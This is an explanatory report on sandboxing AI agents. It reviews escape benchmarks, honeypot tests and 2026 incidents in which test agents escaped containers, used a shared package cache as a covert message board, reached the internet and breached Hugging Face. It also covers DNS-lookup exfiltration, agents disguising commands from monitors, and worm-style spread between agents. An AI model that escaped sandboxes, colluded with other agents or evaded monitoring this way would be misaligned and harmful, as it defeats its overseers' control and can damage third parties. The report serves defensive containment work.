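Running the supervisor on a separate processor would remove the caches that the two VMs share. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes supervision software that runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors. In this design, the card is on the only path between the agent's computer and the model. It checks the agent's requests, examines the memory of the agent's container or microVM from outside, and can cut the agent off within milliseconds, according to the company. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that Airlock's supervisor could run on a card of this kind in future.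 But Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported hardware, and it is designed for data centres.

Airlock's design also covers laptops and phones, but they would need processors with Arm CCA. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need help from those companies. Until then, the coding agent's developer can get a similar separation by putting the supervisor and the credentials on a second, inexpensive computer that provides the agent machine's only network connection. This setup has no attestation, but an agent that takes over its entire machine, including the host, still has to get past the supervisor to reach the network.

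## Tests of containers and virtual machines

An operator without special hardware must usually choose between a container and an ordinary VM. In 2026, several research groups tested how well these contain a model. Some told a model to escape, some measured what the sandbox exposes, and one left an escape route open to see whether the model would use it.

### Escaping from containers with known flaws

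*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in March 2026. Each task places a model in a container with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a VM, and a file in the VM holds a secret string called the flag. The model must escape the container to read the flag, and it succeeds only if it submits the exact string. A model that escapes is still inside the VM, which AISI describes as hardened, so it can't reach real infrastructure.

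The 18 tasks cover three layers. Four involve orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. Eight involve the runtime, which creates a container and sets its permissions, and six involve the host's kernel. An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. Eight tasks should take a professional no more than about 30 minutes, and the longest should take up to two hours.

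Several conditions favour the attacker. The model is told that it is in a container and has to escape, it has administrator rights inside the container in most tasks, and nobody monitors it. But it has no search tool and isn't told which weakness to look for. Every weakness is already documented, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

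Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although another passage of the paper gives 56% for Opus. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku escaped in 18% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Both leading models did well on the two easiest levels, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and never succeeded at level 4 or 5.

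GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, despite being newer than GPT-5. The paper suggests that a change in training may have weakened its skills. But GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before its tokens ran out. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Some of the difference in scores may therefore be due to refusals and early stopping rather than weaker skills.

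Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so almost any attacker could afford a hundred. The trend in success rates is an average over many flaws. A model might make no progress on a particular flaw until its budget passes some threshold, so the paper warns against concluding from failures at 100,000 tokens that a model can't exploit a flaw.

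In another experiment, the model received a hint that revealed the weakness. Hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks. They helped GPT-5 at small budgets but made little difference at larger ones.

The researchers soon updated their results by testing newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. It failed 14 times, which would be a success rate of about 84% if it also made 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed between 30 and 32 times. These models had 40 times the original token budget, so the improvement isn't all due to better models.

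All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crashed sandbox, as did about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failures. The paper counts a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if someone investigates crashes, but many operators use software that automatically restarts crashed containers, which would give the agent another attempt.

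The researchers planted the weaknesses, so the results show how well models exploit a flawed container, not how often real containers have such flaws. Operators can avoid many of the easier weaknesses by configuring containers carefully and installing updates promptly. The paper also cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and put the container inside a VM.

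### One virtual machine at three patch levels

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a test of that minimum. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a VM and read a flag file on the host. The VM used QEMU and KVM, common virtualisation software for Linux, and ran on the researcher's development machine.

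After about an hour, the agent crashed the host while testing an attack on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. Although the attack failed, the researcher counts this as an escape because a little more work would probably have made it succeed.

The researcher then installed the latest kernel available in Debian 12, an older version of the operating system. This time the agent escaped, using flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. Debian 12 had not yet received those fixes. Finally, the researcher built a minimal QEMU from the newest source code. The agent escaped again after roughly 12 hours, using three zero-days and a kernel flaw. Newer kernels no longer had that flaw, so the machine in this test was not fully updated either.

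Other test conditions also make the result hard to apply elsewhere. The researcher had switched off the host's protections against processor flaws. The agent noticed and tried to exploit this, but the attack was too unreliable, and the final escape did not use it. The agent also started outside the VM, with remote access to it, so that a crash inside would not end the test. From there it may have learned details of the host that a confined agent could not see. The researcher restarted the host by hand whenever it froze, whereas a real operator might have taken the first freeze as a warning.

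Twelve hours is also a very uncertain estimate of the delay, because it comes from a single run. If escapes happen at a constant rate, as in the earlier formula for the risk to a fleet, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to escape runs from about 3 hours to 20 days. A test on one machine also can't support the title's claim about VMs in general. But it refutes any claim that an ordinary VM with the newest QEMU will always contain an agent, and an operator who needs a delay of weeks can't assume such a VM provides it.

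The researcher also ran the agent against Firecracker, a microVM system designed to have a very small attack surface, which is the code that an attacker can reach. The agent again froze the machine by exploiting kernel flaws that newer versions had fixed, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits doesn't report how long this attempt lasted and accepts that more time might have changed the outcome. If it also lasted 12 hours, we could be 95% confident only that the average time to escape is more than about 4 hours. That range almost entirely overlaps QEMU's, so the two runs alone can't show that Firecracker is stronger. The better reason to think it is stronger is its smaller attack surface.

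### Comparing sandbox engines without attacking them

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on one server, with default settings, by measuring properties that should affect how hard it is to escape. They did not try to escape, and they chose not to replay old attacks because a replay shows only whether that particular attack still works.

To measure attack surface, they ran the same workload in each product and counted the kinds of request that reached the host's kernel. They also checked whether a program inside could reach each of 14 operating-system features associated with past attacks. They used another 28 probes to look for information about the host.

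| Product and its engine | Type | Kinds of request to the host kernel | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| e2b (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 |

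Arrakis made the fewest kinds of request to the host but exposed the largest number of risky features. The feature count is misleading for comparing different types of sandbox, because most of the features belong to the agent's own kernel in a microVM but to the host's kernel in a container.

The number of host details a sandbox reveals is more closely related to its type. A program inside the container could learn the host's processor model, kernel version and disk serial numbers. An attacker can use a kernel version to choose a suitable attack, and a serial number identifies the machine permanently.

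Of seven standard Linux protections, gVisor applied four by default and microsandbox applied none, although microsandbox's operators can add them. Daytona applied one, and its operators can add five of the others only by changing its source code.

The study's findings on patches matter most to an operator choosing a product. When researchers and developers coordinated the disclosure of a flaw, the engine's developers typically had a fix ready the same day. But most products ship with a specific version of an engine, and some took more than 471 days to move to a newer one. The version that e2b installed by default on customers' own servers had not changed for 399 days. An operator could therefore choose Firecracker for its small attack surface and get a copy more than a year old. Similar delays between a fix and its delivery helped the agent in the Trail of Bits test.

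Andronchik and Lokhmakov also compared each engine's published flaws and use of fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs). gVisor had the best fuzzing programme, and none of the microVMs had continuous public fuzzing. Therefore, none of these five products offers both a separate kernel and the most thorough testing.

They chose not to combine their measures into one score because operators have different needs. That seems right, since no product does best on every measure. The measurements can help an operator rule out a poor choice, but they can't be used to estimate how long a sandbox would delay a hostile agent, because a small attack surface may still contain a serious flaw.

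### Whether an agent tries to leave

Most agents have ordinary work to do and no instructions to escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do in that situation. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the sandboxes range from light Linux isolation to gVisor and full VMs, and all run inside a hardened outer sandbox.

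Each sandbox has an easily found weakness, either a mistake in its settings or a publicly known flaw, so the result depends little on hacking skill. The model gets a routine system administration task, which is sometimes impossible to complete from inside the sandbox. Outside is something useful, such as a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or call for a thorough search, but they never permit the model to leave.

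Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Siren measures whether the model looked at or tried to reach anything outside the sandbox, whether it used what was there, and whether that use was misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow it. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task permits this.

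Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its products and, according to Infobae, warned that the rates don't estimate how often models behave this way in real use.

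The relevant figure depends on what the operator wants to protect. If a coding agent must never open a file outside the project folder, it breaks that rule by reading a colleague's payroll file, even if it does nothing with the contents. In that case, the 21–32% is more relevant than the 0.6–1.6%, although it includes unsuccessful attempts.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the model's instructions described the sandbox and listed six rules. Under one rule, the model was to stop and tell someone if it lacked access it needed. For the four recent models, the rate dropped to about 2% or less, according to the company announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, Clubic reports. Separately, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox reduced attempts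 by 7 to 33 percentage points.

Anthropic also combined the rules and the reporting tools with a filter that checks each command before it runs. Five of the six models then showed no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that two of the models completed around 9% fewer tasks as a result. Even if a model ran all 1,700 scenarios without misaligned use, we could be 95% confident only that its true rate in such scenarios is below about 0.18%.

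The four recent models mentioned in 43–67% of scenarios that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers can't tell whether suspicion made the recent models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care. They also can't fully explain why misaligned use fell so much. Training that discourages models from crossing boundaries probably helped, but they say it doesn't account for Mythos 5.2's result.

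### Inclination and the two standards

For best-effort containment, an agent's inclination to leave is as important as its ability. Let q be the chance that an agent tries to escape during a session, and p the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of an escape in that session is then:

q × p

The model in SandboxEscapeBench is instructed to escape, so the benchmark mainly measures p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Siren mainly measures q, the chance that the agent tries, because the way out is easy to find. If 40% of attempts succeed and the agent tries in 2% of sessions, it escapes in 0.8% of sessions. Changing the agent's instructions in a way that halves q would halve the number of escapes without any change to the sandbox.

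A hostile agent always tries to escape, so q, the probability of an attempt, is 1 and the risk of escape is 40%. If one session in 50 is hostile, perhaps because of a prompt injection, these sessions account for about half of all expected escapes. Telling the agent the rules hardly helps in those sessions, because a hostile agent can ignore them. A low q measured on honest agents is useful for estimating accidents, but applying it to all sessions can greatly understate the total risk.

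For the same reason, inclination can't support a full guarantee, which has to cover every behaviour of the agent. Good behaviour in Siren doesn't show that a model isn't hostile, since a hostile model that recognised the test could behave well until it ended. Infobae reports Kaviani's view that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, so the question will become whether they resist the temptation to use them. That may well be true of honest agents, and it makes tests like Siren more valuable, but an operator who assumes hostility has to improve the boundary itself. Anthropic seems to agree, since 杨 reports its warning that these measures don't replace correct settings and patches.

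### What a failed escape attempt proves

When an agent fails to escape, the operator learns only that this agent, with this budget, didn't get out of this version of the sandbox on this occasion. There may still be a way out. Every task in SandboxEscapeBench had a known working solution, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 failed every time on the five hardest. A few months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on all five.

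How much a failure should reassure the operator depends on how good the attacker is at finding flaws that do exist. Let h be the operator's estimate, before the test, that the sandbox has an exploitable flaw, and d the chance that the attacker would find and exploit it. After a failed attempt, Bayes' rule gives the chance that there is still a flaw:

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

If the chance of a flaw before the test, h, is 50% and the attacker would succeed against 90% of such flaws, a failed attack lowers the chance to 9%. If the attacker would succeed against only 40%, the chance falls to 38%. If the flaw is beyond the attacker's ability, the chance stays at 50%, however often the test is repeated.

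An operator can estimate d by planting known flaws in copies of the sandbox and counting how many the agent exploits. Benchmarks like SandboxEscapeBench are well suited to this, but the estimate will probably be too high for zero-days, because the model may have read about the known flaws in training but has to discover a zero-day itself. The operator should also check the record of each failure, because an agent that refused, gave up early or suspected a test did not make a full attempt.

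The absence of escapes in ordinary use is weaker evidence still. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on an automated search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used the company's own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something forbidden. It did find that models had used incorrect settings, without compromising any outside system. This is reassuring about those evaluations, but a transcript in which the model never attacked the boundary can't show whether the boundary would have held.

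An agent that stays inside its sandbox can also learn things its operator would rather keep private. AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside network access except to language models, and told it to find out as much as it could about its situation. The agent identified AISI and the operator's full name, mapped part of AISI's cloud systems, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. If a hostile agent could pass such details to later sessions, the next escape attempt would start with better information.

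## Incidents in which agents left their sandboxes

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the company is the main source for what its own staff saw and did.

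### The isolation OpenAI relied on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Each agent worked in its own container, with a shell and other ordinary tools but no direct connection to the internet.

Like the coding agent, these agents had to install packages. OpenAI let them contact its internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a service that downloaded packages from public registries for them. Many research jobs shared the service and logged in with the same credential.

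OpenAI therefore relied on the container to separate each agent from the host, and on network controls to limit where it could connect. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, which had its own internet connection. A stronger container would not have closed that route, because the agents could contact Artifactory from inside their containers.

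### From the first notes to the intrusion

OpenAI traces the first unexpected file that agents left in Artifactory to 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a task it could not finish without internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the material it needed, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

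An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the activity continued. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get around the network limits. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

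This continued until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the takeover and took the service offline. They rebuilt it without the shared credential and blocked the parts with known flaws. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, having found another previously unknown flaw.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face by using credentials that its users had accidentally published and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the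 attack.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. A faulty test can therefore make an agent search as persistently as a designer would expect an adversary to.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff back to ExploitGym. A day later, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same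 incident.

Some earlier accounts need correcting. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) said the escape happened within an hour, but OpenAI's later timeline shows attempts, some of them successful, going back to May. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted OpenAI calling one model "pre-release", but the company now describes it as a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, played a smaller part.

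The exact hours are still uncertain. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites Hugging Face's record of a command run with administrator rights on an outside system at 04:01 on 9 July, more than seven hours before OpenAI's first confirmed access of that kind.

The accounts also differ on motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents wanted answers to the test, and OpenAI still describes the episode as an attempt to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

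### Protection, detection and reaction

Schwartau's rule, P > D + R, requires a boundary to hold for longer than detection and reaction take together. OpenAI's dates allow a rough test of the rule in two rounds, measuring time from the earliest attempt the company describes. OpenAI does not say when the takeover of Artifactory began.

| What the agents gained | Protection | Detection | Reaction |
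|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in May | 18 days (8 to 26 May) | About 18 days, when an internal team noticed | 40 days, until Artifactory went offline on 5 July |
| Control of Artifactory | Unknown | One day after the takeover on 26 June | 8 days, until 5 July |
| Internet access after the rebuild | 35 hours (6 to 8 July) | 13 days, until the alarm on 19 July | 5½ hours, until staff began stopping the tests |

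In May and June, staff noticed early enough to limit the damage but did not stop the agents. In July, they noticed far too late, though they then reacted within hours. A faster alarm would have fixed only the July failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as both missed and not acted on. OpenAI says that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, which responders had identified on 27 June. Schwartau's rule is useful only if detection counts as complete when someone who can stop the agents understands the danger, rather than when a tool raises an alarm.

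Protection fell from 18 days to 35 hours, though the tasks and the number of agents also changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. However, OpenAI had trained some of the July agents while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and replacing a container erases an agent's files but not what the model learned in training. Progress can also survive a reset through old files. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights.

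An alarm could still have prevented the worst harm. About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July. If staff had again needed 5½ hours to react, an alarm in the first 70 hours would have been soon enough. Dubach reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack.

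### Broken, missing and overly permissive boundaries

In this incident, OpenAI had put a service between the agents and the internet, and the agents got internet access by exploiting flaws in it. The defence is better software, or a design in which one flaw isn't enough to give agents access.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Here, setup mistakes had left the tests without their intended isolation. A malicious package that Mythos 5 published in a public registry ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, about three months before the public learned of it.

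A missing boundary is the easiest of these failures to find. A simple program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address before each run, and any successful connection shows that something is wrong. No comparable test can show that a boundary has no undiscovered flaws.

The OpenAI agents also ran code at Modal, a cloud provider, where a customer had published a service that anyone on the internet could use. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's own isolation had held (quoted in Willison, 2026). That appears to be true, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents used the customer's service as a base for the attack.

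The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to create the message board, because the boundary permitted too much. Wijk and colleagues write that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages, and that Artifactory was apparently not designed to keep its users from communicating. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. Its example is a gym agent whose limits covered which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. An allowlist controls only which resources an agent can reach, as Anthropic's engineers learned from Claude Cowork.

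OpenAI's next publicised case combined two of these problems. An agent in a training run got past a filter on name lookups, the requests that computers make to find a website's numeric address. It used such lookups to query an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent broke a boundary in the sense that it defeated a filter, but it could do this only because the sandbox still passed some lookups to the outside.

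In Lampson's terms, a DNS lookup is a legitimate channel, since the sandbox has to send a name out and receive an address back. It can also carry far more than most covert channels. If the agent made one lookup a second and hid 100 bytes of text in each, it could send out a 256-bit key in a single lookup. An operator can prevent this by answering lookups inside the sandbox from a fixed list, but must then add every new address by hand.

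### Green's argument about shared services

The message board raises a broader question about what it means to isolate an agent. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes it up in an essay of September 2026. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. In a passage that Willison quotes, he reasons as follows:

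1. Text that an agent reads can change what it does.
2. Agents in separate sandboxes used a package cache they had in common to pass on instructions, and the agents that read them behaved differently as a result.
3. An agent that acts on such a message may also pass it on.
4. Personal agents belonging to different people share email, chat channels and documents, which can serve the same purpose as the cache.

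These conditions make possible a worm, a harmful program that spreads by copying itself. A sandbox around each agent would not stop it, because the agents would spread it through services they are allowed to use. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although he had not seen this happen outside experiments.

How far such a message spreads depends on r, the average number of new agents each recipient passes it to, counting only agents that act on it. The kth step reaches about rᵏ new agents. With r = 2, the tenth step alone reaches 1,024 agents. With r = 0.5, the message soon dies out, having reached an average of two agents, including the first. To prevent an epidemic, an operator has to keep r below 1, which doesn't require blocking every message. An operator can do this directly by preventing agents from writing where others will read.

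The July incident strongly supports the first two steps. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and about 58% of those that took part that week joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. The agents were never isolated from each other in the sense of noninterference, because one agent's actions changed what another could see in the cache.

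The last step is less certain. OpenAI's agents had similar unsolvable tasks, and some came from a model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that agents had learned to improvise ways to communicate and that the training had rewarded this. A personal assistant that receives a strange instruction by email has less reason to follow it. Green's argument is therefore strongest for fleets of similar agents with one operator. For agents with different owners, it shows that a route exists but not how readily a message would spread.

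### Would correct configuration have been enough?

The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a poorly built sandbox is easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have produced a very different result. He thinks the main problem is that buyers can't tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He recommends a public scheme that scores seven layers separately, including the file boundary, the network boundary and the handling of credentials. On its strength scale, a rule the agent can ignore gets 1 out of 4, and one the operating system enforces irreversibly gets 3.

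This view explains the Anthropic incidents well, since correct settings would have provided the missing isolation. It also explains parts of OpenAI's incident. Removing the shared credential earlier would have blocked the route agents used to become administrators in June. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks, and OpenAI confirms that agents used a recent public kernel flaw on 19 July.

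But the events of 5 to 8 July are hard to explain as bad settings, because no setting can repair a flaw that nobody has discovered. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, blocked the parts it knew to be flawed and stopped the first few escape attempts. The agents still found a new way out in 35 hours.

According to GitLab, an agent that can take over a service on its allowlist can reach everything that service can reach. To find the true reach of a sandbox, an operator has to start with the services on the allowlist, add everything those services can contact, and repeat until nothing new appears. OpenAI's agents could reach Artifactory, which could reach the whole internet. Lampson's transitivity rule from 1973 lets a confined program call another only if that program is trustworthy or also confined. The rule would have ruled out this arrangement, because Artifactory had serious flaws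 and an open connection to the outside.

The reply is right that "correct configuration" would have closed the route the agents used, if it includes a package service with no internet connection of its own. Staff could copy approved packages into the service, though agents would have to wait for anything new. This standard is much stricter than the one OpenAI was trying to meet, and agents could still use the service as a message board. To satisfy Green's objection as well, each agent would need its own copy of the service or read-only access to a shared one.

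### What the laboratories changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required microVMs for all work in that research environment and at first cut off all the environment's outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

The permanent design that OpenAI announced in August closely follows the lessons of the incident. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines with no internet connection, either direct or through another service. At most, they can use a cache of internet content for specific jobs. Two independent sets of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these agents share.

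OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If the responders can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Detection and reaction would then take about an hour together, compared with 13 days in July. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied, and the next one may look different.

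The rule about pausing may be more valuable than the monitors. On 27 June, staff received an alarm and had a correct explanation for it, but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

In September, about a month after OpenAI announced the new design, an agent again reached an outside service, so the network controls still had a gap. This time OpenAI stopped the affected run and then, by 25 September, said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. This response was far more cautious than the one in June, but OpenAI lost a lot of work as a result.

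Anthropic's first response was also to suspend some of its work. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures limit the damage while engineers repair the sandbox, but they don't improve containment.

### What incidents can't show

Incident reports cover only the escapes that someone noticed, and a sandbox that holds usually produces no report. Three escapes in a thousand sessions would therefore produce the same three reports as three in a billion. To estimate λ, the escape rate, an operator needs to know the total hours that agents ran, how many agents tried to escape and how many escapes went undetected. OpenAI's report gives none of these totals, and the 1,200 agents on the message board are not a count of all those that tried to escape.

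Records of the incident may also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but they are a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months.

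The July incident also can't show how often OpenAI's products would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Like the results from Siren, this finding helps estimate the risk of accidents but not the risk from a hostile agent.

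## What restrictions cost users, and how products reduce the cost

After the July incident, OpenAI cut its riskiest agents off from the internet. The coding agent's developer can't do the same, because the agent has to reach its model provider and sometimes install a new package. Restrictions can also slow the work or leave some of it undone, but these effects were modest in the earlier tests of Airlock and CaMeL. Interruptions and setup work are probably a bigger problem, because they lead people to switch the protection off.

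### Approval fatigue

The simplest way to control an agent is to ask the user before each action. Claude Code began this way. It could read files freely but needed permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users had approved about 93% of these requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each, an effect called approval fatigue.

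Even careful users could have produced the 93% approval rate, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if the other 7% were unwanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of carelessness, from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they were probably less careful than they reported. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

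*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested how well people can control an agent with rules they write in advance. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. They blocked less of this overreach with their own rules than they did by approving each action, or than an automated reviewer did. Most of their rules required the agent to ask first, which brought the prompts back, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

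Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. In about 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had allowed all actions without prompts.

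A hostile agent can also keep asking. If a user mistakenly approves 5% of harmful requests, an agent that makes 20 different ones has a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰). Having a second model review requests instead avoids user fatigue, but repeated attempts can still succeed. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a model reviews each command. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. The company recommends using auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

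Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This is a sensible way to supervise an honest agent that drifts off course. It does little against a hostile agent, because copying a password takes only a second and the user is unlikely to interrupt in time.

### How a boundary reduces interruptions

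If nothing else limits what a command can do, the user has to judge each one before it runs. If a sandbox prevents every command from writing outside the project folder or using the network, the worst result is the same for all of them, and the user can accept that risk once. The user then only has to decide on requests to go beyond those limits.

Claude Code's sandbox works this way, using controls built into the operating system. Commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would have 16 instead, and if each takes 15 seconds to read properly, the user would spend four minutes on them rather than 25. Both the 84% and the 93% are Anthropic's own figures, and its account doesn't include the number of users or sessions they cover.

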